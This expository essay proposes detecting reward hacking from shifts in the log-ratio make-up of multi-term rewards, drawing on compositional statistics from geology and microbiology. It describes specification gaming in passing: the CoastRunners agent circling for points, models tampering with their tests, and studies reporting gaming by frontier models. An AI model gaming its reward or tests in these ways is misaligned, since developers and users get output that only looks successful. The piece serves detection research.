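# Detecting specification gaming from shifts in the make-up of multi-term rewards

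## Rewards with several terms, and the idea of watching their shares

Specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, happens when an AI system scores well on the reward its designers wrote but fails at the goal they had in mind. For current language models, the reward is often a sum of several scores, such as one for a correct answer, one for a short answer and one for the right format. A system can raise the sum by exploiting whichever score is easiest to exploit. The training software already computes each score, so a developer could track each one's share of the total and look for shifts.

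Geologists and biologists have long worked with data in which only the proportions matter. Percentages in such data can produce correlations that have nothing to do with the rocks or organisms, and since the 1980s many statisticians have preferred to analyse logarithms of ratios between the parts. It is not yet known whether these methods help with rewards.

### How training on a reward works

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure changes the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is called the reward, and the designers' goal affects training only through it. The system's current way of choosing what to do is called its policy, which for a language model is the probability of each possible answer. As an example of the scale, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model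 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a first version of the model for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 sampled answers per question.

That first version's reward was the sum of two equally weighted terms. The accuracy term checked the final answer against the known one, or ran the code against its tests. The format term checked that the reasoning sat between the prescribed tags. The model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for the next version DeepSeek added a term for language consistency, the fraction of words in the target language. The new term made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the output more readable.

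Rewards tend to grow in this way, since designers want several things at once and no single automatic score covers them all. Another motive is reward shaping. A system that gets a reward only on finishing a long task may never stumble on success, so designers add smaller rewards along the way. The usual formula is a weighted sum,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

where each r is a reward term and each w is a number that the designers choose to express how much the term matters. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a study from the chip company NVIDIA, trained a coding model on three terms: the proportion of test cases the program passes, a point for staying under a length limit (available only to programs that pass all their tests), and a point for running without errors. A program that runs cleanly and does nothing useful would collect the last point and no other. Their models did not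 end up there, and adding the error term left the pass rates about where they had been. But the sum leaves that route open.

The weights give designers less control than one might expect. In a mathematics experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers and for keeping answers under 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). The length term reached its maximum within about 100 training steps, while correctness dropped. They then cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and to 0.5, but the proportion of overlong answers barely changed. On a set of hard competition problems, it clearly rose only when the weight was 0.25. When one term is much easier to satisfy than another, the model often learns to satisfy the easier one whatever the weights. So designers cannot tell from the weights alone what a model is learning, and they have to look at the terms during training.

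Several of the cases further on use a training method called GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the current policy produces a group of answers, and the reward function scores them all. The method then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

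Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, with limits on how far the policy may move. When a reward has several terms, developers usually add them up and apply the formula to the sum. A term's share of the logged reward therefore doesn't measure its influence on the policy, for two reasons. If every answer in a group gets the same format score, the subtraction removes it, and the format term has no effect on learning for that question, however large its part in the total. The division also hides the size of differences. As Liu and colleagues point out, two answers with totals of 0 and 1 receive the advantages −0.71 and 0.71, and so do two answers with totals of 0 and 2.

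### When the score and the goal come apart

The best-known example of specification gaming involves CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each round so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

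Accounts of the case differ on what the points for targets were. DeepMind (2020), in an overview of specification gaming, describes them as a shaping reward given to the agent on the way to finishing. If there had also been a separate reward for finishing, the reward would have had two terms, and the targets' share would presumably have climbed towards 100 per cent as the boat settled into its lagoon. But according to OpenAI, whose researchers ran the experiment, the points were the game's own score. If so, the reward had only one term, whose share was always 100 per cent, and watching shares would have been useless.

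Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put the general problem into a formula. Write J₁(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns under the stated reward, and J₂(π) for what it earns under the true objective, the thing the designers wanted. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A reward and a true objective are a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the reward and lowers the true objective. The paper's example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. Suppose the robot gets a point for the attic only. Switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic then raises its reward from 0 to 1 and lowers the owner's benefit from 2 to 1, so the pair is hackable. If the robot gets a point each for the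 attic and the bedroom, no such change exists, even though it still gets nothing for the kitchen.

That outcome depends on the robot having only eight fixed plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies may choose at random, with probabilities that can vary freely, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score. Almost every reward that people write is hackable in this sense. The paper stresses that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking, so designers still have to find out from the training run whether hacking occurred. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition should also separate reasonable stand-ins for the goal from rewards that were never related to it, and should set a level of true reward below which the behaviour counts as hacking. The second requirement is the important one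 for detection, because it makes measuring the true objective part of the definition.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) apply a simpler test to language models in use. An action games the specification if it scores highly with the evaluator but the developers or users did not intend it. Every frontier model they tested, including Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, did this at least sometimes in most of their eight settings. They also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found that the training raised the rate of gaming by 32 to 170 per cent.

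According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), exploits of this kind usually emerge during training. A high reward goes together with real quality at first, but under continued optimization pressure the policy moves into regions where the reward no longer measures what it should. If this is right, methods that look for a change over time have the period of normal training they need for comparison.

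### The proposal

The procedure itself is short.

1. For every answer, log each reward term separately, after multiplying it by its weight.
2. Average each term over the batch of answers in a training step.
3. Divide each average by the total of all the averages. The result is the term's reward share.
4. Follow the shares from step to step.
5. When the mix shifts, ask which term moved.

An invented model has three terms, each scored from 0 to 1. Correctness has weight 2 and averages 0.6, brevity has weight 2 and averages 0.3, and format has weight 1 and averages 0.2. The contributions are 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which add up to 2.0, so the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

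Statisticians call dividing by the total "closure", and they call a set of parts like this a "composition". *Lecture Notes on Compositional Data Analysis* (Pawlowsky-Glahn, Egozcue and Tolosana-Delgado, 2011) sets two conditions for a composition, and reward logs can fail both: all the parts must be strictly positive, and they must carry only relative information.

The condition on signs is harder to meet in practice. Penalties are negative, and some ordinary scores can be too; the correctness term in a tool-use experiment by Liu and colleagues runs from −3 to 3. Averages can also be zero, and zero has no logarithm. In one variant of that experiment, the model never learned the required format, and none of its answers on the final benchmark used it. *The chiPower transformation* (2022), which proposes an alternative to log-ratios, names zeros as their main disadvantage.

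A reward log also contains the total, which closure discards, leaving only relative information. Suppose the brevity score in the example doubles to 0.6 and nothing else changes. The contributions are now 1.2, 1.2 and 0.2, and the shares are 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08. Suppose instead that brevity stays the same while correctness and format both fall by half. The contributions are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and the shares are again 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08. A developer would be pleased by the first change and alarmed by the second, but only the total distinguishes them. It rises from 2.0 to 2.6 in the first case and falls to 1.3 in the second.

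A geologist with a bag of sand usually cannot recover the lost total, but a developer has it in the same file, so plotting the raw averages may well be enough for many purposes. The advantage of shares is that proportional changes common to all terms cancel. If a batch of harder prompts cuts every term by a fifth, all the raw averages fall but the shares stay the same. It is unclear how often terms move together like this, since a hard mathematics problem lowers the correctness score but leaves the formatting as easy as before.

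### Ratios instead of percentages

When brevity doubled in the example, the share of correctness fell from 60 to 46 per cent, although the model answered exactly as many questions correctly as before. All shares have to add up to one, so a rise in one of them forces a fall elsewhere. A log-ratio avoids this. It is the logarithm of one part divided by another, and for the shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 the three possible pairs give

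- correctness to brevity: ln(0.6 / 0.3) = 0.693
- correctness to format: ln(0.6 / 0.1) = 1.792
- brevity to format: ln(0.3 / 0.1) = 1.099

The contributions 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give the same three log-ratios as their shares, because the total cancels in every ratio. The logarithm makes the measure symmetrical, because inverting a ratio only changes the sign of its logarithm. When brevity doubles, the log-ratio of correctness to format stays at 1.792, while the two log-ratios involving brevity each change by ln 2, or 0.693.

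With ten terms there are 45 pairs, and it is handy to have one number per term. The centred log-ratio, or clr, divides each part by the geometric mean of all of them. For K parts the geometric mean g is the K-th root of their product, here the cube root of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1, which is 0.262. Then

clr of a part x = ln(x / g)

and the three values are 0.828, 0.135 and −0.963. They always add up to zero.

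| | Correctness | Brevity | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution before | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Share before | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| clr before | 0.828 | 0.135 | −0.963 |
| Contribution after brevity doubles | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Share after | 0.462 | 0.462 | 0.077 |
| clr after | 0.597 | 0.597 | −1.195 |

The last row shows a weakness. Only brevity changed, but all three clr values moved, because the formula divides every term by a geometric mean that includes brevity. Templ (2026), in *Log-Ratio Propagation on the Simplex*, gives the exact amounts. If one of K parts grows by a factor δ, its own clr rises by (1 − 1/K) ln δ and every other clr falls by (1/K) ln δ. With three terms, doubling brevity raises its clr by 0.462 and lowers each of the other two by 0.231. The term that changed shows the largest movement, so it can still be identified if it changed alone. If two or three terms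 change at once, identifying them becomes guesswork.

Since the clr values add up to zero, one of them is redundant, and some standard statistical methods break down on redundant data. The isometric log-ratio, or ilr, which goes back to Egozcue, Pawlowsky-Glahn and Mateu-Figueras (2003), in *Isometric Logratio Transformations for Compositional Data Analysis*, describes K parts with K − 1 coordinates and keeps all distances intact. There are many ways to choose the coordinates. One choice for three parts, which *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) writes out, is

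z₁ = (1/√2) · ln(x₁ / x₂)

z₂ = √(2/3) · ln(√(x₁x₂) / x₃)

Shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give z₁ = 0.490 and z₂ = 1.180. The coordinate z₁ compares correctness with brevity, and z₂ compares those two together with format. After the doubling they are 0 and 1.463. The ilr coordinates are convenient for calculation, but because neither belongs to a single term, they are awkward for explaining to a colleague what went wrong. *Aitchison's Compositional Data Analysis 40 Years On* (2022), a reappraisal of the field that John Aitchison founded, concludes that good practice does not require ilr and that plain log-ratios between pairs perform well. That seems right for a reward with three or four terms.

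One number for the size of the whole shift is the Aitchison distance: subtract the old clr values from the new ones, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. In the example,

√(0.231² + 0.462² + 0.231²) = 0.566

and the ordinary distance between the two pairs of ilr coordinates is the same 0.566. Fixed weights have no influence on this figure, since a constant weight adds the same amount to a log-ratio before and after. A shift in percentage points does depend on the weights. The price is that small terms count as much as large ones. A format term that contributes 0.002 to the total and doubles to 0.004 also produces a distance of 0.566, although hardly anything about the reward has changed.

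### Three questions to keep apart

Detecting a change in the make-up of the reward takes arithmetic and a decision about how large a change should raise an alarm. Industrial statisticians use control charts with calculated limits to make that decision.

Pairwise log-ratios help most in identifying which term changed. In the example, both log-ratios that involve brevity moved and the third did not, so brevity changed relative to the other two terms. Only the raw averages show whether brevity rose or the others fell.

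The log-ratios do not show whether the change was an exploit. A distance of 0.566 with brevity as the moving term fits a model that has learned to leave out padding as well as it fits one that has stopped checking its work, provided the correctness term does not register the difference. The term that moves may also be the wrong one to suspect. If a coding model learns to tamper with its tests, the share of the correctness term goes up. Telling an exploit from an improvement requires measuring the true objective with a test that was not used in training.

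Searches of preprints up to December 2026 found no published attempt to apply log-ratio methods to reward logs. The closest work is an audit in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026), which uses plain differences to compare the average of each reward term before and after training. Most work on detection takes a different approach. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, tested how well detectors could identify when reward hacking began in six training runs. It gave them the model's outputs, the grading rubrics and the total score, but deliberately withheld the breakdown of the reward. All log-ratios in the training cases below are therefore new calculations from published tables, and the researchers who ran those experiments did not report or check them.

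## False correlations in rock and soil analyses

Geochemists usually report the make-up of a rock as percentages by weight of silica, alumina (aluminium oxide), iron oxide and so on, which add up to 100. Suppose a 100-gram rock contains 50 grams of silica, 15 of alumina, 10 of iron oxide and 25 of everything else. If hot water seeping through deposits another 25 grams of silica, the total becomes 125 grams and the percentages become 60, 12, 8 and 20. Alumina seems to have fallen by a fifth, although none of it has left the rock. In a collection of such rocks with different amounts of added silica, the percentages of alumina and iron oxide would both correlate negatively with that of silica. They would also correlate perfectly with each other, because the added silica dilutes both by the same factor.

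According to EXPLORE (2017), the newsletter of the Association of Applied Geochemists, geochemists have long noticed that correlations in their data often make no sense given the minerals in the samples. In 1960, Felix Chayes, a petrologist at the Carnegie Institution's Geophysical Laboratory, became the first geoscientist to study the problem systematically, though a warning about it had appeared in statistics much earlier.

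### Two correlations that arithmetic creates

Karl Pearson pointed out in 1897 that ratios with a common denominator correlate even when the original quantities do not. If X₁, X₂ and X₃ vary independently, X₁/X₃ and X₂/X₃ still correlate because both are small when X₃ is large.

To get the size of the effect, write e for the relative deviation of a quantity from its mean, so that e = 0.05 means 5 per cent above the mean, and v for the standard deviation of e. If the deviations are small,

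X₁/X₃ ≈ constant × (1 + e₁ − e₃)

X₂/X₃ ≈ constant × (1 + e₂ − e₃)

The two ratios have only e₃ in common. Apart from the constants, their covariance is therefore v₃², and their variances are v₁² + v₃² and v₂² + v₃². The correlation is

r ≈ v₃² / √((v₁² + v₃²)(v₂² + v₃²))

and when all three quantities vary equally in relative terms, this is v²/2v², or 0.5.

The same formula appears in Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*. If someone measures three bones in each of many human skeletons, shuffles all the measurements, groups them in threes at random, and divides two measurements in each group by the third, the ratios will still correlate, probably at close to 0.5. Pearson called this "spurious correlation". An exercise in the book uses his data on skulls, whose breadth, height and length have coefficients of variation of 3.89, 3.50 and 3.24 per cent. When these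 measurements are combined at random, the formula gives a correlation of 0.43 between breadth/length and height/length.

Taking logarithms doesn't remove the false correlation between ratios with a shared denominator. The logarithm of X₁/X₃ is ln X₁ − ln X₃, and the logarithm of X₂/X₃ is ln X₂ − ln X₃, so both contain ln X₃. If the logarithms of X₁, X₂ and X₃ are independent and have equal variance, the two log-ratios have a correlation of exactly 0.5.

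Chayes's problem was the constant sum. Suppose a composition has K interchangeable shares, meaning that every share has the same variance σ² and every pair has the same covariance c. The shares always add up to one, so their sum has no variance. But the variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances, and there are K of the former and K(K − 1) of the latter:

0 = Kσ² + K(K − 1)c

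This gives c = −σ²/(K − 1), and dividing by σ² gives the correlation

r = −1/(K − 1)

For two shares it is −1, for three it is −0.5, and for ten it is −0.11. Nothing about the rocks entered the calculation.

Real shares are seldom interchangeable. Aitchison (1984), in *The Statistical Analysis of Geochemical Compositions*, gives the general rule that the covariances of one part with all the others add up to minus the variance of that part. At least one of these covariances must therefore be negative, and a part with a large variance must have large negative covariances with some of the others.

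With three parts the constraint is complete. Since x₁ + x₂ = 1 − x₃, the sum of the first two has the same variance as the third, and so

r₁₂ = (σ₃² − σ₁² − σ₂²) / (2σ₁σ₂)

When a reward has three terms, the standard deviations of their shares determine all three correlations between the shares, so computing the correlations adds no new information.

Hoping to correct for the effect, Chayes and the statistician William Kruskal proposed a test in 1966 of whether the observed percentages could have come from amounts that varied independently. Kork (1977), in *Examination of the Chayes-Kruskal procedure for testing correlations between proportions*, analysed the equations behind the test and concluded that identifying real correlations between the original amounts is "essentially impossible", even with many variables and a large sample. As Aitchison explains, many different sets of amounts lead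 to the same percentages. The altered rock above could weigh 125 grams or two kilograms, and different guesses at the total weights of a set of samples imply different correlations between the amounts.

### Lanthanum and yttrium in Northern Ireland

The Tellus survey measured 52 chemical elements in 6,799 soil samples from Northern Ireland. *Aitchison’s Compositional Data Analysis 40 Years On* uses these data to compare two imaginary geochemists. The first expresses each element as a share of the total of all 52 and finds a correlation of 0.479 between lanthanum and yttrium. The second studies only the nine rare earth elements, expresses each as a share of the total of those nine, and finds a correlation of −0.344 between the same two metals. From the same measurements, the first would report that the metals occur together and the second that they replace each other.

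*Compositional Data and Log-ratio Analysis* (Greenacre and Primicerio, 2013) gives a smaller example that is easier to check by hand, with the shares of four fatty acids in six samples from a study of marine animals. The table below shows two of the four, labelled 20:5 and 18:4, before and after leaving out a third, 18:0, and rescaling the remaining shares to add up to one.

| Sample | 20:5, of four | 18:4, of four | 20:5, of three | 18:4, of three | ln(20:5 / 18:4) |
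|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B6 | 0.217 | 0.054 | 0.353 | 0.088 | 1.391 |
| B7 | 0.196 | 0.050 | 0.403 | 0.103 | 1.366 |
| D4 | 0.294 | 0.039 | 0.302 | 0.040 | 2.020 |
| D5 | 0.228 | 0.020 | 0.237 | 0.021 | 2.434 |
| H5 | 0.351 | 0.423 | 0.369 | 0.445 | −0.187 |
| H6 | 0.221 | 0.511 | 0.235 | 0.543 | −0.838 |

The two fatty acids have a correlation of 0.357 when shares are calculated from four acids and −0.139 when they are calculated from three. The correlation changes because samples B6 and B7, in the first two rows, contain a lot of 18:0 (39 and 52 per cent). Leaving it out nearly doubles their other shares, while the shares in the other four samples hardly change. The last column is the same for both sets of shares. The formula for three parts also works here and reproduces the −0.139 from the standard deviations of the three rescaled shares alone.

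### Aitchison's two requirements

John Aitchison, a Scottish statistician working in Hong Kong, presented his alternative method at the Royal Statistical Society in January 1982 and expanded it into a book in 1986. He thought geologists had heard enough warnings. In the 1984 paper, he compares them to people who keep being told that opening a can of beans with a flint will make a mess, and he presents his method as a can opener.

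His method starts from two requirements. *Scale invariance* means that the result must not depend on the size of the sample. If a laboratory crushes twice as much of the same rock, every amount doubles, but the conclusions should not change. *Subcompositional coherence* means that if one scientist has data on all the parts and another has data on only some of them, they "should make the same inference about relations within the common parts", as *The Mathematics of Compositional Analysis* quotes the 1986 book.

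Percentages meet the first requirement, because dividing by the total removes the size of the sample. They fail the second, as the two geochemists with the Tellus data found. Ratios between parts meet both. Multiplying a whole sample by a factor q leaves the ratio of any two parts alone, since

qx₁ / qx₂ = x₁ / x₂

and reducing the composition to three parts divides both by the same subtotal, which cancels as well:

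(x₁ / (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)) / (x₂ / (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)) = x₁ / x₂

Aitchison took logarithms mostly for convenience, because variances and covariances of plain ratios are awkward to handle. He proposed replacing the covariance of two shares with the covariance of two log-ratios, such as ln(x₁/x₂) and ln(x₃/x₄). The new covariance describes how two ratios vary together, so it does not directly answer whether element 1 varies with element 2, which is what most geochemists had asked.

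Assuming scale invariance also means deciding that absolute size does not matter. *Aitchison's Compositional Data Analysis 40 Years On* gives the example of fish whose proportions change as they grow. A researcher who looks only at the proportions cannot see that they depend on size.

### What the centred log-ratio leaves unsolved

Closure also distorts correlations between centred log-ratio (clr) values. These values always add up to zero, so their sum has no variance either, and by the derivation above, interchangeable clr values correlate at −1/(K − 1). This correlation is −0.02 for the 52 elements of the Tellus data, which is small enough to ignore, but −0.5 for three reward terms, the same as for the shares.

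Clr values are not coherent in Aitchison's sense either. Leaving out one part changes the geometric mean in the denominator, so the correlation between two clr values can change even though both of their parts remain. The difference between the two clr values is unaffected because it is the log-ratio of those two parts.

According to *Partial Correlations in Compositional Data Analysis* (2019), correlations between clr values "have found little acceptance", although they are perhaps the closest such data allow to a genuine correlation. The paper recommends partial correlations, which measure how the log-ratios of two parts to a common reference vary together after removing the influence of all the remaining parts. The result does not depend on the choice of reference, but it still depends on the number of parts. For K independent quantities whose logarithms have equal variance, the partial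 correlation is +1/(K − 1), which is the closure effect with its sign reversed. With three parts, the method gives Pearson's 0.5 because there are no remaining parts to adjust for.

Another option is to use the variance of a single log-ratio instead of correlation. If two parts always keep the same proportion, their log-ratio is constant and its variance is zero. In the Tellus data, the smallest variance is 0.0062, for samarium and ytterbium, with samarium at about 2.4 times the level of ytterbium almost everywhere. The largest is 5.06, for bromine and neodymium. This statistic is coherent and good at finding parts that move together. It is much less useful for finding parts that move in opposite directions, because two unrelated parts that both vary a lot can also produce a large variance.

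### The dispute over log-ratios

Aitchison wrote that geologists would probably find log-ratio covariances needlessly complicated at first. He replied that statisticians already accept special methods for directions on a circle or a sphere, so they should not expect standard methods to work on percentages. He also hoped that editors would reject papers that used the standard methods.

The evidence in that paper is weaker than its tone suggests. It analyses 25 specimens each of four rock types, hongite, kongite, boxite and coxite, but Aitchison reveals partway through that he simulated the data from the kind of distribution his method assumes. A single log-ratio component captures 94.2 per cent of the variability of hongite, and the method straightens a curved pattern that the usual analysis of percentages cannot. These results show how the method behaves when its assumptions hold, and he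 refers readers to other papers for real rocks. In *Another Look at the Constant Sum Problem in Geochemistry*, Rollinson (1992) applied log-ratios to basalts from the Kilauea Iki lava lake in Hawaii and gneisses from the Limpopo Belt in southern Africa. He reported geologically "sensible" results and urged his colleagues to switch. Agreement with what geologists expect is some evidence, but not a strong test, since a method that confirms expectations can still be wrong.

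A practical objection to ratios is that they can add noise. The University of Potsdam's *MATLAB Example to Illustrate John Aitchison’s Log-Ratio Transformation, Part 4* (2025) discusses sediment cores, in which researchers often divide calcium by titanium. Titanium is usually about a hundred times scarcer, and its measurements are much noisier. Dividing by it, with or without taking the logarithm, spoils a clean calcium signal and gains nothing if titanium varies only through dilution and measurement error.

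Greenacre and Primicerio describe the same weakness. A component that averages 0.03 per cent can easily go from 0.01 to 0.05, a ratio of five, while one that averages 10 per cent might range from 6 to 14, a ratio of about 2.3. They therefore give rare parts less weight. Another remedy is to choose a better denominator. The reappraisal of Aitchison's work tried each of the 52 Tellus elements as the denominator and settled on aluminium, which is abundant and steady. The distances between samples then agreed almost perfectly with those from all 1,326 possible log-ratios. In a reward, a format term worth one per cent of the total is therefore a poor denominator.

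Michael Greenacre and his co-authors go further in the reappraisal and question whether coherence has to be exact. They tested a method that works with the shares themselves, scales each part by its average, and handles zeros. They compared the distances between elements in the full data with the distances after cutting the data down to a subset. For the nine rare earths, the correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.972, and rose to 0.998 when they first took square roots of the shares. This agreement is close enough for many purposes, such as grouping soils by geological age.

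But these are the same nine elements among which lanthanum and yttrium changed from a positive correlation to a negative one. The overall pattern can stay almost the same while the correlation between one pair changes sign, and a developer who suspects that two reward terms compete needs to know about that one pair. Agreement in the tests was also less reliable in the smallest subsets. Geneticists with thousands of parts can probably accept approximate coherence, but rewards with three or four terms are more like the data Aitchison started from in 1982, which had between three and ten parts.

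*Accounting statement analysis at industry level* (2023), which applies log-ratio methods to company accounts, warns that a minimal set of pairwise log-ratios can be chosen in several sensible ways, and that the choice affects the distances between samples. It recommends clr values for distance-based analyses. With three or four reward terms, there is no need to choose a subset, because there are only three or six pairs to compute.

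Some geochemists solve the problem differently, using knowledge of the rocks. Stanley (2019), in *Closure in compositional data analysis*, asks whether closure is always such a hazard and points to methods that Tom Pearce and others developed in the late 1960s. Pearce divided every element by one that the geological process leaves unchanged. Almost fifty years later, Nicholls and Russell reviewed the approach and demonstrated it on lava that erupted from Mauna Ulu in Hawaii in 1970 and 1971.

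In the invented rock at the start, alumina could serve as the fixed element. The ratio of silica to alumina rises from 3.33 to 5, an increase of 50 per cent, which is exactly how much silica the water added. The ratio of iron oxide to alumina stays at 0.67. Dividing by alumina is safe because, in Pearson's formula, if the amount of the denominator doesn't vary, v₃ is zero and so is the spurious correlation. But the geologist has to know from another source which element stayed fixed, because the percentages alone cannot show it.

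### Reward terms that look like rivals

In the earlier example, correctness, brevity and format contributed 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to the reward. Suppose that the three averages fluctuate independently from one training step to the next, each by the same small percentage of its own mean. No term has any influence on another. The correlations a developer would find depend on what goes into the calculation:

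| Pair | Raw averages | Reward shares | clr values | Log-ratios to the remaining term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and brevity | 0 | −0.93 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and format | 0 | −0.42 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Brevity and format | 0 | 0.06 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

The correlation of −0.93 between the correctness and brevity shares arises only because the two terms together make up nine tenths of the reward, so when one share grows the other has to shrink. It could easily be mistaken for strong evidence that the model is giving up correct answers to write shorter ones. The clr values suggest a milder tradeoff, which doesn't exist either, and the log-ratios in the last column suggest that the terms support each other.

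A real trade-off between two reward terms shows up in their raw averages, as it did when Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for correct and short answers, so a developer should look for it there. But if both terms drift over a long run, their averages will correlate for that reason alone, so the changes from step to step are a better guide than the levels.

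## Gut bacteria counted only as shares

Microbiologists used to study gut bacteria by diluting stool samples, growing the bacteria on plates and counting the colonies. In *Count your blessings*, a member of Jeroen Raes's laboratory in Belgium recalls reading an early DNA-based survey in 2005. It reported only proportions, with no counts of bacteria, which was "pure horror" to people trained to count colonies.

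Most such surveys read a gene called 16S rRNA, which all bacteria have in slightly different versions. The laboratory extracts DNA from a small part of the stool, copies the gene many times, and loads a small part of the copies into a sequencing machine, which reads as many fragments as it has room for. Gloor, Macklaim and colleagues (2017), in *Microbiome Datasets Are Compositional*, compare the machine to an area with a fixed number of slots for animals. In the wild, ladybugs can move into a tiger's territory without affecting the number of tigers. When all the slots are full, however, each new ladybug has to replace a tiger or another ladybug. The number of reads from a sample therefore affects how precise the shares are but is unrelated to how many bacteria there were.

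### Two changes with the same shares

Suppose a gut contains 100 units each of two species. One drug changes the amounts to (200, 100), and another to (100, 50). The first doubled species 1 and the second halved species 2, but in both cases the shares become two thirds and one third, and the log-ratio rises from 0 to ln 2, or 0.693. Morton, Marotz and colleagues (2019), in *Establishing microbial composition measurement standards with reference frames*, point out that infinitely many other changes also lead to a ratio of 2:1. Species 1 could have quadrupled while species 2 doubled, or both could have declined.

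The missing piece is easy to write down, since an amount is a share multiplied by the total:

change in ln(amount) = change in ln(share) + change in ln(total)

For species 1, the logarithm of the share rises by 0.288 under either drug. The first drug raises the total from 200 to 300, which adds 0.405, so the logarithm of the species' count rises by 0.693 and the count doubles. The second drug lowers the total from 200 to 150, which subtracts 0.288, so the count does not change. Sequencing measures only the change in share, and taking log-ratios does not recover the change in the total.

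This matters because totals vary a lot. The Raes laboratory found up to tenfold differences in the density of bacteria between healthy people, and fiftyfold differences once it included patients. Shares can also move in the opposite direction to amounts. *Proportionality* (Lovell, Pawlowsky-Glahn and colleagues, 2015) used measurements of the absolute amounts of 3,031 messenger RNAs, the molecules that carry instructions from genes, in yeast cells deprived of a key nutrient. In the first three hours, 1,399 of the RNAs became scarcer while their shares rose.

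### False links between species

To learn which bacteria compete or help each other, biologists usually start by correlating their shares. Friedman and Alm (2012), in *Inferring Correlation Networks from Genomic Survey Data*, tested this on data from the Human Microbiome Project, which sampled 18 sites on the human body. At each site, they correlated the shares of every pair of species (strictly, clusters of similar DNA sequences) and linked the pairs whose correlation was strong enough. In the vaginal samples, one *Lactobacillus* species appeared to suppress many others.

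They then shuffled the data by giving each species in each sample a count drawn at random from that species' counts across all samples, which removed any real relationship between species. After they converted the counts to shares, the dominant *Lactobacillus* still correlated negatively with the others. It makes up so much of the community that when its share rises, the other shares have to fall together.

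To estimate the real correlations, Friedman and Alm developed a method called SparCC. It starts from the variance of the log-ratio of two species, which does not depend on the total:

var(ln(x₁/x₂)) = v₁² + v₂² − 2r₁₂v₁v₂

Here v₁ and v₂ are the standard deviations of the logarithms of the true amounts, and r₁₂ is the correlation between those logarithms. The left side is known, but the right side has more unknowns than there are equations. K species give K(K − 1)/2 equations, one for each pair, with K(K − 1)/2 unknown correlations plus K unknown standard deviations. To solve them, SparCC assumes that there are many species and that each one's correlations with the others average out to about zero. This gives approximate standard deviations, which are put back into the equation to calculate a correlation for each pair. The method then sets aside the most strongly correlated pair and repeats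 the calculation.

If SparCC's network is taken as the truth, ordinary correlation of shares produced three false links for every true one and missed 60 per cent of the true ones. The true interactions in these samples are unknown, so these figures only show how far the two methods disagree, though later papers often cite them as a finding that three quarters of the apparent interactions were false. Better evidence for SparCC is that it found no significant correlations in the shuffled data and was more accurate than ordinary correlation in simulations where the truth was known.

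Friedman and Alm also found that the distortion depends on how evenly a community is divided among its species. They measure this by an effective number of species, which equals the actual number if all are equally common and approaches one if a single species dominates. They advise against ordinary correlations when the effective number is below about 50. The same formula gives 2.5 for reward shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

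SparCC would not help with a three-part reward. Three parts give three equations, which three standard deviations can satisfy with every correlation at zero, so the basic procedure returns a correlation of zero for all three pairs whatever the data. Friedman and Alm note that detecting any dependence requires at least four parts, and the approximation is meant for many more.

### Proportionality as a replacement

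Lovell and colleagues object to SparCC's assumption that correlations between amounts are small on average. If they are, the total of many species will be roughly constant, which Lovell and colleagues do not want to assume. They argue that without further information, we can infer nothing about correlations between amounts from correlations between shares.

One relationship does survive the loss of the total. If two shares always keep the same proportion to each other, so do the amounts, because both shares have the same denominator. Lovell and colleagues therefore look for pairs with a small log-ratio variance, and divide it by the variance of one part to give it a scale:

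φ = var(ln(x/y)) / var(ln x)

A φ of zero means perfect proportionality. Of about 4.6 million pairs of yeast RNAs, 424 had a φ below 0.05. The largest cluster contained 96 RNAs, 66 of which code for proteins of the ribosome, which makes the cell's proteins. This makes biological sense, since a ribosome needs its parts in fixed proportions.

The scaling brings back some of the original problem. Erb and Notredame (2016), in *How should we measure proportionality on relative gene expression data?*, showed that it can create spurious proportionality. The log-ratio variance in the numerator doesn't depend on a total or a reference, but the variance of a single part in the denominator does. A reference that fluctuates a lot inflates the denominator and makes φ look small. Erb and Notredame prefer a symmetric coefficient, ρ, which the software package *NetCoMi* also offers:

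ρ = 1 − var(ln(x/y)) / (var(clr x) + var(clr y))

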